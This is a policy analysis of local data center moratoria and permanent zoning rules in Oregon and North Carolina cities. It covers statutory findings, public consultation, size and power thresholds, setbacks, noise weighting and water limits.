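To justify a moratorium by a shortage, the city must show that water, sewer or similar capacity would otherwise run out while the moratorium is in effect. The findings must compare expected demand with capacity and identify how much capacity the city has already committed. The moratorium may cover only the areas where the shortage would occur. Within 60 days, the city must also adopt a program to correct the problem, as Counsel Stack's *Correction program; procedures* sets out.

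A pause to write zoning rules usually has to rely on compelling need. For land in a city or on its growing edge, the council has to find that:

- existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the area
- the pause will not unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or of commercial and industrial facilities
- other ways of achieving the same goal are unsatisfactory
- the harm from not pausing outweighs the effects on other local governments, such as development that moves there
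- the city has the resources to finish its new rules before the pause ends

A moratorium based on these findings can last no more than 120 days, although the council may extend it after another hearing.

The board interprets compelling need strictly. In 2015 it reviewed a 120-day marijuana moratorium that Columbia County, northwest of Portland, had adopted after voters legalized recreational use (State of Oregon, 2015). The county believed that zoning rules could deal with the harms it expected. The board decided that this undermined the case for a moratorium, because the county could write those rules through its normal planning process. The county wanted to avoid amending its zoning code twice, but the board considered that administrative convenience and did not accept it as a compelling need.

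That decision is a problem for any Oregon city that pauses data centers to write zoning rules for them. The city has to explain why it can't write the rules while still accepting applications. Its best answer is that a developer could apply in the meantime and vest under the old rules. This argument is more persuasive when a developer is already looking for land.

In a 1990 case from the coastal city of Bandon, the board held that a city could rely on reasonably available information, without commissioning difficult or expensive studies. But it rejected findings that did not explain why building under the existing rules would necessarily cause irrevocable harm.

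Section 197.540, *Review by Land Use Board of Appeals*, allows a local government, a state agency or a person whose interests a moratorium substantially affects to ask the board to review it. An owner who cannot build what the zoning allows qualifies, even if the owner did not speak at the hearing. The board reviews the record that the council had when it voted, and it invalidates the moratorium if the evidence does not support the required findings. Challengers have 21 days after the adoption becomes final to request a review.

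### Hillsboro and Woodburn

Hillsboro's council unanimously adopted the 120-day version on July 27. City Attorney Chad Jacobs had told councilors that this was the most state law allowed. According to Bartholomew, the city already had 35 data centers and at least seven more sites under construction or in permitting, all of which could continue.

The council posted notice on a Sunday morning for a meeting 24 hours later, Mike Rogoway of The Oregonian said in KLCC's *Just say no to data centers* (2026). Mayor Beach Pace said more notice would have let companies rush in applications before the pause took effect. The local chamber of commerce objected that the council should have consulted the people affected and finished its normal planning process first. Another business group and three unions, including those for electricians and carpenters, also opposed the moratorium.

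Portland General Electric and clean energy advocates had a narrower objection, asking the council to leave out battery storage because they argued it makes the power supply more reliable. Councilors Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris agreed that batteries are different from data centers but said the city needed to understand the effects of both. The moratorium on battery storage is harder to justify, because the statute requires a compelling need for everything the city stops.

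A day's notice to residents can be lawful in Oregon because the 45 days' notice that the law requires goes to the state department. Hillsboro would have had to send that notice by June 12, a few days after its council's first two work sessions on the subject, but the city's published timeline does not mention the notice. Washington State, by contrast, lets a local government adopt a moratorium first and hold the hearing within 60 days, Walker and Zeigenfuss reported.

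Hillsboro's findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm the local environment or economy, but they identify enough questions and concerns to justify time for study, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro*. That may fall short of the statute, which requires a council to find that existing rules cannot prevent irrevocable harm. The full findings could make a stronger case than the city's summary does.

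The city did better on resources. It reassigned staff, warned that this might slow housing work, and scheduled the council's two readings of the first code amendments for September 15 and October 6, well before the pause was due to end on November 24. In the Bandon case, the board accepted less from that city, which had outlined the measures it was considering, hired extra staff and concluded that it could finish in time.

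Woodburn, a city between Portland and Salem, followed on September 14, when its council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium. The city had no data center applications, but Verrus, the company behind the Salem project, had looked at sites there. City Manager Scott Derickson said a single data center "could exceed the capacity" of the city's water supply, and that it was unclear whether the city's water plan allowed it to allocate that much. OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) also reported that several residents had asked for restrictions a month earlier.

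Woodburn would have trouble proving a shortage of public facilities under the statute, although Derickson's concern sounds like one. The shortage must be one that would occur during the moratorium, and a data center approved in the fall of 2026 would not need cooling water until it was built. The city would also need figures on its capacity and commitments. In a 1991 case from Jacksonville, in southern Oregon, the board accepted engineering reports that the city's water storage was already below the required minimum. Woodburn's 120-day term suggests that the city relied on compelling need instead, with water as the harm.

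The table applies the Oregon time limits to the three cities, assuming that each held its final hearing and started its pause on the day of the vote.

| City | Vote | Latest date for notice to the state | Last day of a 120-day pause | End date the council chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River | April 27, 2026 | March 13, 2026 | August 25, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| Hillsboro | July 27, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
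| Woodburn | September 14, 2026 | July 31, 2026 | January 12, 2027 | January 12, 2027 |

Woodburn's notice would have been due before the residents made their request in August. Staff knew of Verrus's interest, so they may already have been preparing a moratorium. Salem's council dealt with the delay openly by voting in August to begin the process of adopting a moratorium.

### Washington County's "de facto moratorium"

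Instead of a moratorium, Washington County's commissioners drafted a resolution that acknowledged residents' concerns and established what Megaw reported as a "de facto moratorium." Most of the restriction already came from the county's zoning, which allows data centers only on certain industrial land. About 93% of the county's unincorporated land is rural. Only eight parcels qualified, and all of them already had buildings on them.

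This is a sensible option for a government with almost no suitable land, because it needs no findings and has no 120-day limit. Calling it a "de facto moratorium" is risky, though, because Oregon law uses that term for delaying or stopping permits without formally adopting a moratorium. Section 197.524 requires a government that does this to adopt either a formal moratorium or a strategy for public facilities. The county is legally safe if it accepts applications and refuses those that its zoning does not allow. If it held back an application that met the zoning rules, it would need a formal moratorium, which it has declined to adopt.

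### The legal force of Hood River's resolution

Hood River also had almost no suitable land, but its council did declare a moratorium. The halt to applications, as Gorge Radio described it, appears to fit the statutory definition and resembles Stayton's refusal to consider annexations until the city had finished its inventory.

The pause's length, 248 days from April 27 to December 31, exceeds the statute's 120-day limit for a pause based on compelling need. Such a pause would have ended on August 25 unless the council extended it, and there was no report of an extension that summer. The limit does not apply to a pause based on a shortage of public facilities, but councilors publicly cited the gap in the code, the environment, jobs and the speed of construction elsewhere. None claimed that the city was about to run out of water or sewer capacity.

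It is also doubtful that Hood River gave notice. Staff would have had to write to the state department by March 13, a month before the council discussed the idea and asked for a draft. They could have done so if Councilor Doug Stepina had raised the subject privately by then, but Columbia Gorge News gave no sign of this in its account of the April 13 meeting. Its report on the April 27 vote does not mention a notice, a public hearing on the moratorium or written findings. The city could still have records of these, so whether Hood River gave notice and adopted findings remains unknown.

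The stated purpose would also have been hard to defend. The papers for the April 13 meeting said the code update would give the city time to "evaluate impacts" and develop zoning standards. Columbia County made a similar argument in 2015, and the board answered that a county should write its zoning rules in the normal way. Hood River was already doing that through its code update.

Hood River has not publicly explained whether it considered the resolution a moratorium under the statute. The length of the pause suggests that it did not, or that nobody checked. A council following section 197.520 would probably choose 120 days, as Hillsboro and Woodburn did, but Hood River chose the end of the year, which gave it time to finish the code. The use of a resolution does not settle the question, because Hillsboro also adopted its moratorium by resolution.

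Walker called the Hood River measure "largely symbolic" and added that it "establishes council concerns around large-scale data centers," which offers some support for reading it as a statement of policy. But the city has nowhere to put a large data center, so even a binding moratorium would be largely symbolic, and Walker may have been referring to the lack of land.

The reporting on Hillsboro is even weaker evidence. Bartholomew called Hillsboro's moratorium the state's first, and OPB's September article on Woodburn mentioned temporary bans in Hillsboro and Salem but not Hood River's. It seems more likely that the reporters had not heard of a small city's vote that affected no project than that they knew of the resolution and decided it did not count. Neither article discusses Hood River's legal position.

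The uncertainty would matter if a developer applied. Under a valid moratorium, staff could refuse the application. If the resolution was only a statement of policy, they would have to accept it and judge it under the code in force when the developer applied, which had no data center standards.

Even a defective moratorium can become difficult to overturn. In a 1997 case from St. Paul, a small Oregon city, the board held that it could not invalidate the original adoption of a moratorium because nobody had appealed within 21 days. Hood River's deadline was May 18 if its resolution became final on the day of the vote, and no appeal was reported. Few people had a reason to appeal, since no developer was waiting and hardly any owners had suitable land. A developer whom the city later turned away might still challenge that refusal, and the board can review an extension of the moratorium separately.

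Hood River had time to follow the full procedure. If staff had notified the state the day after the April 13 meeting, the council could have held its hearing at the end of May and adopted a 120-day pause that ran until late September. One extension could then have kept the pause in effect past December 31. The findings would have been the hard part, because the council would have had to show a compelling need to stop projects that nobody had proposed and that the city had almost no room for.

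## How residents took part

North Carolina law required Asheville to hold a public hearing before pausing data centers and requires another before the council adopts permanent rules. In between, the city chose to consult residents through a survey and two online sessions. Charlotte, the state's largest city, did much more to consult residents during its own pause. Hood River organized no consultation on data centers, although residents could speak at council meetings and comment on the wider development code update.

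Asheville's consultation had no published results by early December 2026. The main weakness in its design is that staff would have little time between hearing from residents and finishing a draft.

### Asheville's first round

Residents could comment through a form at the bottom of the city's project page. The form was available by mid-November, so they didn't have to wait for the survey. They could also phone or email planning staff, or sign up for updates.

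The City of Asheville planned to open its online survey on November 30 but listed no closing date. It also scheduled two information sessions on Google Meet, one at noon on Tuesday, December 1, and the other at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, December 9. Residents had to register with an email address, a phone number and a zip code, and the city would send them a link an hour before the start. The city promised to post the slides and a recording afterward, so someone who missed the December 1 session could watch it later and then use the comment form.

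After the sessions, staff were to summarize what residents told them and post the summary on the same page. The city said it would consider "any reasonable concerns" when drafting the rules. It did not say how staff would decide which concerns were reasonable, or whether they would explain why they set others aside.

When Asheville was looking for a new city manager in 2025, it ran a survey and held in-person listening sessions, then released the raw data along with its own summary of the results. More than 275 residents took part, according to the local news site Rewind Asheville. Raw data from the data center survey would let residents check the summary against what people wrote.

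### Commenting on the draft

Residents can comment again when the draft goes to the Planning and Zoning Commission in February 2027 and when it reaches the City Council. They will then be able to respond to actual figures, such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from houses. They will probably have less influence over the general approach, because staff will have built the draft around it.

The Asheville council committee that reviewed the moratorium in June hears only live comments during its meetings. Members receive voicemail and written comments beforehand, according to the City of Asheville's *Planning, Economic Development and Environment Committee* page. If the draft rules come back to the committee, a resident who writes in will reach the members but not the other people in the room.

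The council also does not have to follow the comments it receives. On the night it adopted the moratorium, it voted 6–1 to move $19.2 million in federal disaster recovery money into repairing single-family homes. Most of the 75 comments the city had received over 30 days criticized the plan, either because each repair cost so much or because the money would come from apartments and infrastructure, according to Asheville City Council minutes. The council had a serious reason to approve the change, since about 150 households were seeking repairs. Staff grouped the comments by theme, but their summary did not show whether any comment had changed a councilor's mind. A similar summary on data centers would have the same limitation.

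A hearing on a draft can also fail because hardly anyone knows about it. In Fayetteville, in the southeast of the state, the planning commission held hearings on draft data center rules in October 2025 and February 2026. Nobody spoke at the first, and one person spoke at the second. CityView (2026) reported that by June there was a public backlash and a clash at City Hall. Officials had learned very little from the low attendance about what residents would accept. Asheville's early round makes this less likely because it gives people a reason to follow the drafting of the rules months before the formal hearings.

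### What Asheville residents have said so far

The only published comments date from June. At the June 16 committee meeting, resident Michelle McKinney welcomed the moratorium and told members that people had questions about whether large data centers fit the city's climate and infrastructure goals. McKinney hoped the year would give them "the chance to answer" those questions, 828newsNOW reported.

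Five people supported the moratorium at the council's hearing a week later, but the minutes do not give their reasons. The minutes record only one criticism, that the city was ruling out negotiating for benefits. The city has separately said that it was hearing more concerns from residents, mostly about noise, water and energy, but not how many people raised them.

As of early December, no one had published an account of what residents wrote in the comment form, how they answered the survey, or what they asked at the December 1 session. The city had promised its summary only after the December 9 session. The comments of a few speakers in June don't show whether Asheville residents as a whole support or oppose any particular rule.

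### What residents could still change

The survey was due to open 160 days into a 365-day pause. Staff had always planned to spend the first several months on research. That order has some merit, because residents can ask better questions once someone has worked out how much water and power different kinds of data center use.

The drafting schedule is a more serious problem. The city planned to write the draft toward the end of 2026, which leaves staff only about three weeks after December 9, including Christmas, to read the comments, summarize them and work them into the rules. Staff probably had an outline before the consultation started, and comments that arrive late in drafting tend to change only details.

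After the December 9 session, 196 days of the pause would remain, so the city has some room to adjust this schedule. If the commission reviewed the draft in March instead of February, staff would have another month to use the responses, and the review would still finish more than three months before the pause ends. But the council would have less time with the draft, and the end of the schedule is already tight.

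Some of the main decisions were made before anyone opened the survey. The city has said that its rules will define data centers, restrict where they can go and set enforceable standards for noise, water and energy. It probably cannot ban them completely. Councilor Sage Turner, who does not think large data centers suit Asheville, acknowledged in June that state law limits a city's power to prohibit some land uses. A resident who writes only "no data centers" therefore gives staff little they can put into an ordinance.

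Other matters appeared to be open, including Turner's question about very small data centers. Staff had not yet decided whether data centers were appropriate anywhere in the city. Councilor Kim Roney asked for experts to take baseline measurements of low-frequency noise, which the usual decibel scale largely filters out. Residents could help here because they know their own neighborhoods. Someone who lives near an industrial site in a mountain valley might know how far a fan can be heard at night, which staff are unlikely to find in another city's code.

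### Who might not take part

Online sessions are convenient for parents of young children and people who can't easily travel, and a recording helps anyone who works at noon on a Tuesday. The sessions are much less convenient for people with poor internet access or little experience of video calls. Those residents could still phone the staff, but they would not hear their neighbors' questions. Some people may also be reluctant to give a government their phone number to attend a public meeting.

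An evening session in a library or community center would have reached some of them at little cost. The city has held in-person sessions before, during its search for a city manager.

Serrano announced both session dates in Spanish on November 18, nearly two weeks before the first, and explained that staff would describe the study and take questions and comments. The city's project page also has a "Translate" button. But the listing for the December 1 session did not mention an interpreter. Unless the city arranged one separately, some Spanish speakers who registered might not have been able to follow the discussion.

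Translations also need checking. Charlotte made a short video about data centers in English and Spanish. In the English transcript, the narrator says the city's moratorium is "not a permanent ban." The Spanish transcript has "aprobación permanente" (permanent approval) instead of the Spanish for "permanent ban." Software may have misheard the narrator, since the transcript also garbles the city's web address, but a resident who relied on the written Spanish would have been misinformed about what the moratorium does.

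### What an open survey can measure

Anyone can answer Asheville's survey, so it is a good way to collect concerns and ideas, which can be useful even if only one person raises them. But its percentages do not show what the whole city thinks, because people with strong opinions are more likely to respond.

Suppose a city has 60,000 adults, half of whom oppose data centers and half of whom would accept them. The opponents care more, so 2% of them answer the survey, compared with 0.5% of the others. The city receives 600 responses from opponents and 150 from everyone else, so 80% of the responses are against data centers. If twice as many people in each group answered, the city would have 1,500 responses and the result would still be 80%, so a larger survey of this kind is not more accurate.

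A pollster avoids this by choosing people at random and persuading as many as possible to answer. A random sample with 750 responses would usually give a result within four percentage points of the true 50%, as long as the people who declined did not differ much from those who answered.

Public hearings have the same problem as open surveys. In November 2026, *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 90% of public comments across hundreds of local government meetings opposed new data centers. But a statewide poll a month earlier found North Carolinians divided over data center development (WSOC-TV, *WSOC/WRAL poll finds North Carolinians are split on data center development*, 2026).

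Self-selection probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Many people who go to a meeting live near a proposed site, while a statewide poll mostly reaches people who don't. Opinion is also changing quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports, from a nationally representative survey, that opposition to data centers in people's own communities had risen sharply since the spring. The 90% figure might be about right for a street next to a planned data center, but it would be a poor estimate for Asheville, where no developer has proposed one.

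The atmosphere at a hearing can also discourage people from taking part. At a packed hearing in Swain County, west of Asheville, only one speaker was cautious about a ban, saying the county would be turning its back on something "before we even understand what it is." The crowd booed and hissed, according to BPR's *Swain County joins the list of WNC communities considering a temporary ban* (2026). Tanner Lawson, vice chair of the county commission, believed that most residents opposed data centers. He may well have been right, but the hearing was weak evidence for it, because the crowd's reaction may have discouraged others who had doubts about a ban from speaking.

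An online survey has the advantage that people can answer in private. Asheville could make its survey more informative by asking for zip codes, reporting the number of responses from each area, and describing the results as the views of the people who responded. If the council wanted to know what the city as a whole thinks, it would have to pay for a survey of a random sample of residents.

### Participation in Hood River

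Hood River's council takes public comment at its meetings, with a three-minute limit for each speaker. In its report on the April 27 vote for the moratorium, Columbia Gorge News did not mention any residents speaking about data centers. There is also no report of anyone doing so when the council renewed the pause in November. Some residents may have spoken, since local reporters don't list every speaker. By contrast, more than 40 people spoke at Klickitat County's September workshop.

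On April 23, four days before the vote, the city held a town hall about federal immigration enforcement, not data centers. About 25 people came, and councilors thought fear of being in public had kept others away. Councilor Anna Cavaleri appreciated listening to residents without the three-minute limit, and Council President Gladys Rivera looked forward to discussing how the city should run future town halls and other outreach. The city could use the same format to consult residents about data centers.

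The council's limited consultation on the pause seems reasonable because the pause affected no known project and hardly any land. The development code deserves wider consultation because it will apply after the pause ends. Staff probably learned little about data centers from the short weekly questionnaires they ran in late 2025, since Councilor Doug Stepina did not raise the subject at a council meeting until April 2026.

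Oregon cities hold public hearings before they amend a development code. It is unclear whether Hood River has held hearings on its new code, or whether anyone has used them to discuss data centers. Residents who know the update as a housing project could easily miss that it might also contain data center standards. If the draft contains such standards, the city should mention data centers in the hearing notices.

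### Charlotte's fuller process

Charlotte started consulting residents much sooner. Supporters of a moratorium packed the chamber at a hearing on May 26, before the council adopted its pause, according to *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026). Most speakers favored a moratorium, and the City of Charlotte recorded their concerns about water, energy, heat and noise.

On July 9, a month into the pause, a focus group of residents met technical experts to review what the city knew about data centers and identify gaps. In an August presentation, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed people taking part in its work on the pause, including water and energy specialists, a vice president of the Data Center Coalition (an industry group) and neighborhood leaders from several council districts. At least two of the residents had spoken at the May hearing. Including people from different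 districts let the city hear from more than just those who had come forward, and the industry representative could answer technical questions in front of critics.

The city then announced a task force of residents, appointed by the council, and technical and industry experts. It was to hold seven recorded meetings and recommend policies. Staff also planned six public sessions, four in person and two online, according to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). The city's *Data Centers Community Feedback Meeting Sept. 10* (2026) advertised one of the in-person sessions for a Thursday from 6:30 to 8:30 p.m., with food beforehand. The evening hours and food make it easier to come straight from work.

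Charlotte's public survey ran from August 25 to October 2, according to the city's *Data Centers* (2026). The city designed it to have residents rank their concerns and choose solutions they might support. A ranking is more useful to people writing rules than a simple question about approval because it can show, for example, whether residents would accept more electricity use in exchange for less water use. Like Asheville's survey, it was open to anyone, so it has the same limits.

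| | Asheville | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause at adoption | 365 days | 150 days |
| First organized consultation during the pause | Survey, due on day 160 | Focus group, day 31 |
| Public survey | Due to open on day 160 | Opened on day 78 |
| Sessions open to everyone | Two, both online | Six, four of them planned in person |
| Task force | None announced | Seven meetings planned |
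| Time left in the pause after the last listed session | 28 weeks | About 5 weeks |

Relative to the length of each pause, Charlotte's survey opened later than Asheville's was due to open. Charlotte had planned to finish the consultation, publish a draft policy and hold a hearing on it before the pause ended on November 5, but this did not happen. Instead, the council's hearing on October 12, ten days after the survey closed, was about whether to extend the pause. Zachary Turner (2026) reported in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that residents asked the council to extend it and workers asked for it to end. The council chose to extend it.

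The City of Charlotte says it compiled the feedback from the six sessions for the council to consider. Its main page on the moratorium omits what residents asked for and how many took part. The task force is using the extension to consolidate its recommendations, and the city intends to hire a consultant to help with the policy language. Nobody can yet tell whether residents shaped the rules, because there are no draft rules to compare with their comments.

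Residents' support for an extension may have influenced the council, but the consultation was not the only reason for the extension. Staff raised the possibility of an extension with the council on September 14, more than two weeks before the survey closed. A simpler explanation is that the city had tried to do too much in 150 days.

Asheville could not easily copy all of this, because Charlotte had more than nine times as many residents in the 2020 census and has far more staff. But Asheville could manage a focus group that meets once or twice, and it would have been most useful in the fall, while staff were still doing their research.

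### A checklist for judging a consultation

A resident or councilor could ask these questions about any consultation on data center rules:

- How many weeks do staff have between the last day for comments and the first draft?
- Has the city explained which decisions are still open, and which ones state law or the council has already settled?
- Can people take part in person, outside working hours, and in the languages they speak?
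- Does the city report how many people answered its survey and where they live, without presenting the percentages as the opinion of the whole city?
- Can anyone read the original comments, with private details removed?
- When the draft appears, do staff explain which suggestions they used and why they rejected others?
- Do residents have enough time to read the draft before the hearing on it?

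## Writing the permanent rules

The City of Asheville wants its rules to protect natural resources while leaving room for "reasonable economic development," but it had published no draft by early December 2026. Other local governments have adopted rules on definitions, locations, noise, water and energy. Several of those rules have gaps that a developer could use.

Hillsboro divided the same work into two phases, with definitions and locations planned for the fall of 2026 and development and design standards for the winter and spring of 2027. According to the city's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*, it needs studies and local evidence first so that the standards can withstand a legal challenge. If the moratorium ended between the phases, a developer could vest under a code that set locations for data centers but had few standards for them. Asheville plans to write all its rules together,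 which avoids that gap but gives staff more to finish at once.

### Hood River's code update

Hood River said in its April papers that the code update would let the city review future proposals under "clear and objective criteria," Columbia Gorge News reported. The city appears to have missed its fall target, and by early December no one had reported that the draft contained data center standards.

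Clear and objective criteria are ones that anyone can check against a plan, such as a maximum floor area. Staff can apply them quickly, and an applicant knows in advance whether a project will pass. But the city has to approve any project that meets them, even one with a problem nobody foresaw when writing the code. A looser standard, such as compatibility with the neighborhood, gives the council more room to refuse but is easier to dispute.

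Hood River probably needs only a short set of rules, because no parcel in the city could hold a standard data center. The city could define data centers as a land use, allow them only in industrial zones and limit each site to, say, 20,000 square feet. That would allow a small server building but prevent a larger one on combined lots.

An Oregon city does not need landowners' consent for such a change, but it must mail them a notice if the new zoning would limit what they can do with their land. Cities sometimes have to compensate owners for new restrictions, but only those on housing, farming or forestry.

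### Defining a data center

Asheville's moratorium defines data centers by use, through an industry classification code. Minneapolis's proposed zoning rules also start with use, and servers that support only the property they are on will usually not count as a data center (City of Minneapolis, 2026). The city's mayor vetoed a first version of the rules in November.

If the rules define a data center by its use, developers can't avoid them by building smaller, but a rented room of servers is treated the same as a 100 MW campus. North Carolina also has plenty of mid-sized data centers, which have long existed in suburban office parks and on university campuses, according to the UNC School of Government's *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina*.

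Floor area is the easiest measure to check. Nashville's first rules for data centers ban them in buildings larger than 500,000 square feet and allow those between 20,000 and 499,000 square feet only in industrial districts, Nashville Scene reported. Fairfax County, Virginia, requires a special review for data centers above 40,000 square feet in commercial areas or 80,000 in industrial areas, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025). In North Carolina, Durham County's nine-month moratorium applies to data centers above 100,000 square feet, according to Jones's *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

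Floor area is a poor guide to power. The 400 MW campus that Charlotte exempted from its pause works out to about 170 watts per square foot of data center space, while the 3 MW project that had to wait works out to about 75. At those rates, a building just under Durham County's threshold could draw either 7 MW or 17 MW, and at 17 MW it would have more than twice as much heat to remove.

A power threshold avoids this problem. Greensboro's council considered a 120-day moratorium for facilities that demand more than 10 MW, according to WFAE's *Greensboro, Randolph officials take steps to address data centers*. Councilor Crystal Black called it a "balanced solution" that would protect residents without stopping economic growth. But a city cannot measure the power use of a building that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rely on the developer's figures. Demand also rises as tenants install more servers.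 A threshold should therefore be based on the capacity of the electrical service, which an inspector can check, and the owner should need a new approval to increase that capacity.

Under the test the City of Hillsboro adopted, a data center is a site's primary use if it accounts for more than 20% of the site's floor area, construction value or electrical capacity, or for more than 20 MW.

Here is how Greensboro's threshold and Hillsboro's test would apply to three invented facilities:

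- A hospital has 500,000 square feet of floor space and 12 MW of electrical capacity. Its server room takes up 5,000 square feet, uses 0.6 MW and accounted for 2% of the construction value.
- A company rents out server space in a 60,000-square-foot hall with 12 MW of capacity. The building has no other use.
- A 100 MW campus has four data center buildings of 150,000 square feet each.

| Facility | Greensboro's 10 MW threshold | Hillsboro's primary-use test |
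|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room | Exempt, at 0.6 MW | Exempt, at 1% of floor area, 2% of value and 5% of power |
| 12 MW commercial hall | Covered | Covered, at about 100% on each measure |
| 100 MW campus | Covered | Covered, at about 100% on each measure and well over 20 MW |

The results match, but small changes would make them differ. If the hall's owner installed only 9 MW, the hall would be exempt in Greensboro but still covered in Hillsboro. If Greensboro counted the whole hospital's demand, the scanners and air conditioning would put the site over the threshold. The ordinance has to specify that only the data center's own demand counts.

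A developer could also divide the campus into ten 10 MW projects so that none is above 10 MW. A city can prevent this by counting buildings together if they share a site, an owner or a substation. Nashville's size limit has a similar weakness if staff apply it to each building separately, because the campus totals 600,000 square feet but no single building is close to 500,000.

Hillsboro's separate 20 MW limit is useful on very large industrial sites. A 30 MW data center at a factory with 200 MW of capacity would use only 15% of that capacity and might also account for less than 20% of the floor area and value, but the 20 MW limit would still cover it. The percentages could also cover a software company that kept servers in a quarter of a small office, which seems excessive.

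Asheville could use a primary-use test to decide what counts as a data center and then set different rules by power capacity. A site below 1 MW might only need to meet a noise limit, while one above 10 MW would need a hearing and full studies. The council could then allow the "micro-nodes" that Councilor Sage Turner asked about without opening the city to much larger projects.

### Choosing where data centers may go

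A city has to choose which zoning districts will allow data centers and how it will approve projects in them. If a use is allowed "by right," staff must approve any project that meets the written standards. For a special use permit, a board holds a hearing and decides from the evidence whether the project meets the standards. With conditional zoning, the elected council or commission rezones a site for a particular project and can agree on conditions with the owner.

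In August 2026, commissioners in Randolph County, North Carolina, unanimously adopted new data center rules that require conditional zoning. They added that requirement during the meeting, according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026). Any application will now come before the commissioners at a public hearing, whatever the land's existing zoning. Under a special use permit, an appeal would have bypassed them and gone to court.

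Conditional zoning suits a use that a county knows little about, because elected officials can weigh the whole project and voters can hold them responsible for the result. It is less predictable for developers, who may spend a lot on plans before learning that the board does not want any data center. Developers gained a protection in July 2026, when North Carolina's permit choice rule began to cover applications for conditional rezoning, according to NCBarBlog's *North Carolina's 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use*.

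Many counties also require a minimum distance from neighbors. The table draws on *Stricter data center regulations approved in Henry County* (Cardinal News, 2026), *Fiscal Court gives final approval to data center regulations* (WKU Herald) and *Macon County moves to restrict data centers* (Perrotti, 2026).

| County | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Henry County, Virginia | Side and rear yards of 1,000 feet next to non-industrial zoning or 500 feet next to industrial zoning; 100 feet from any street |
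| Warren County, Kentucky | 1,500 feet from a residential district and 500 feet from a property line |
| Macon County, North Carolina | 750-foot setback |

Distances like these require a lot of land. In Henry County, a building 300 feet wide and 400 feet deep would cover less than three acres. Next to non-industrial land, it would need a lot 2,300 feet wide and 1,500 feet deep, or 79 acres. Next to industrial land, it would need about 30 acres.

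Few lots in a mountain city like Asheville are likely to be that large and flat. A long setback would protect neighbors, but it could also exclude small, quiet data centers while still allowing a campus by a developer wealthy enough to buy the land. If no lot in the city were big enough, a court might treat the setback as a ban.

Distance also reduces noise less than people may expect. In open air, sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a building from 500 to 1,000 feet away makes it noticeably quieter but far from silent. Hillsides and still night air can carry sound farther. Randolph County requires an applicant to study the effects on homes, schools, hospitals and similar places within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment. A study requirement is more flexible than a setback, but it does not by itself make the applicant move the equipment.

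### Noise limits and low-frequency hum

A decibel limit caps sound pressure at a particular place, usually the property line. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, and most people hear it as roughly twice as loud.

Sound meters usually adjust for human hearing with A-weighting, which gives much less weight to low notes because the ear is less sensitive to them at moderate volume. C-weighting keeps most of the low notes. A steady hum at 63 hertz, near the bottom of a piano's range, might have a true level of 80 decibels. A meter would show about 54 with A-weighting and 79 with C-weighting. The hum would comply with an A-weighted limit of 60 even though people nearby could hear it clearly.

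Randolph County's limit at the property line is 60 decibels or the noise level before construction, whichever is greater. A licensed acoustic engineer must measure the original level and analyze its frequencies. The limit is easy to understand, and the baseline study gives the county evidence if neighbors later complain. But the limit is generous in the countryside. If the night noise level at a rural property is 35 decibels, a data center could raise it to 60 all night, which would sound more than five times as loud.

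The frequency analysis does not solve the hum problem if the limit is a single number. Brian Munley, a physician who spoke at the Randolph hearing, objected that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies, which Munley blamed for poor sleep, anxiety and trouble concentrating. Audible hum at night can disturb sleep. The evidence is weaker that infrasound, which is too low to hear, causes harm at the levels a data center would produce. A city can limit audible hum without resolving that question.

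Prince William County, Virginia, has more experience with this problem because data centers already operate near its Great Oak neighborhood. In June 2025, testers measured sound in a resident's front and back yards at 12:30 and 1:30 a.m. At a meeting on the results, participants heard that low frequencies can be noticeable indoors, and one participant urged the county to focus on C-weighted levels (Prince William County, 2025).

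DeKalb County, Georgia, drafted rules with both A-weighted and C-weighted sound limits, but its commissioners rejected the whole proposal on June 23, 2026, according to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment*. Using both limits is better because the A-weighted limit addresses the whine of fans and the C-weighted limit addresses hum.

C-weighted limits are harder to enforce because wind and distant trucks also produce low-frequency sound, so an owner could reasonably blame a violation on the highway. The Prince William meeting included a presentation on how to isolate the data center's contribution. Measuring at night helps because there is less traffic. Baseline readings also help, and Asheville would need them before any developer builds, as Councilor Kim Roney suggested in June.

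A data center may open with only a fraction of its servers, and its fans run hardest on hot days. The building could therefore pass a test on a cool morning in its first month and fail one two summers later. A city could require another test each time the site reaches a new level of power use, including one in summer.

### Water use and cooling

City staff told the Charlotte council that a data center under construction in the city could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* equates this to the use of roughly 4,000 homes. With two people in each, those homes would have about as many residents as the city of Hood River.

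Data centers differ widely in how much water they use. Google used an average of about 970,000 gallons a day in The Dalles in 2021, as much as about 3,200 homes by the same conversion. Verrus's site in Salem is projected to use about 107,000 gallons a day, as much as 360 homes.

A city can limit the gallons a data center uses, require a particular kind of cooling or require recycled water. A limit on gallons is the most direct, because it leaves the engineering to the developer. It should apply to each day as well as each year. If a city set only a yearly limit of 182.5 million gallons, an average of 500,000 a day, the owner could still use 1.2 million on hot days in July, when the water system is under the most strain, and use less in winter. A daily limit of 30,000 gallons, the amount 100 homes use, would prevent that. The city would need a meter on the site and a penalty that costs the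 owner at least as much as changing the cooling.

Randolph County requires applicants to disclose their estimated daily water use and their water source. The estimate helps officials compare projects, but it does not limit use. The county relies mainly on requiring closed-loop cooling, which a professional engineer must certify. Warren County also requires closed-loop cooling.

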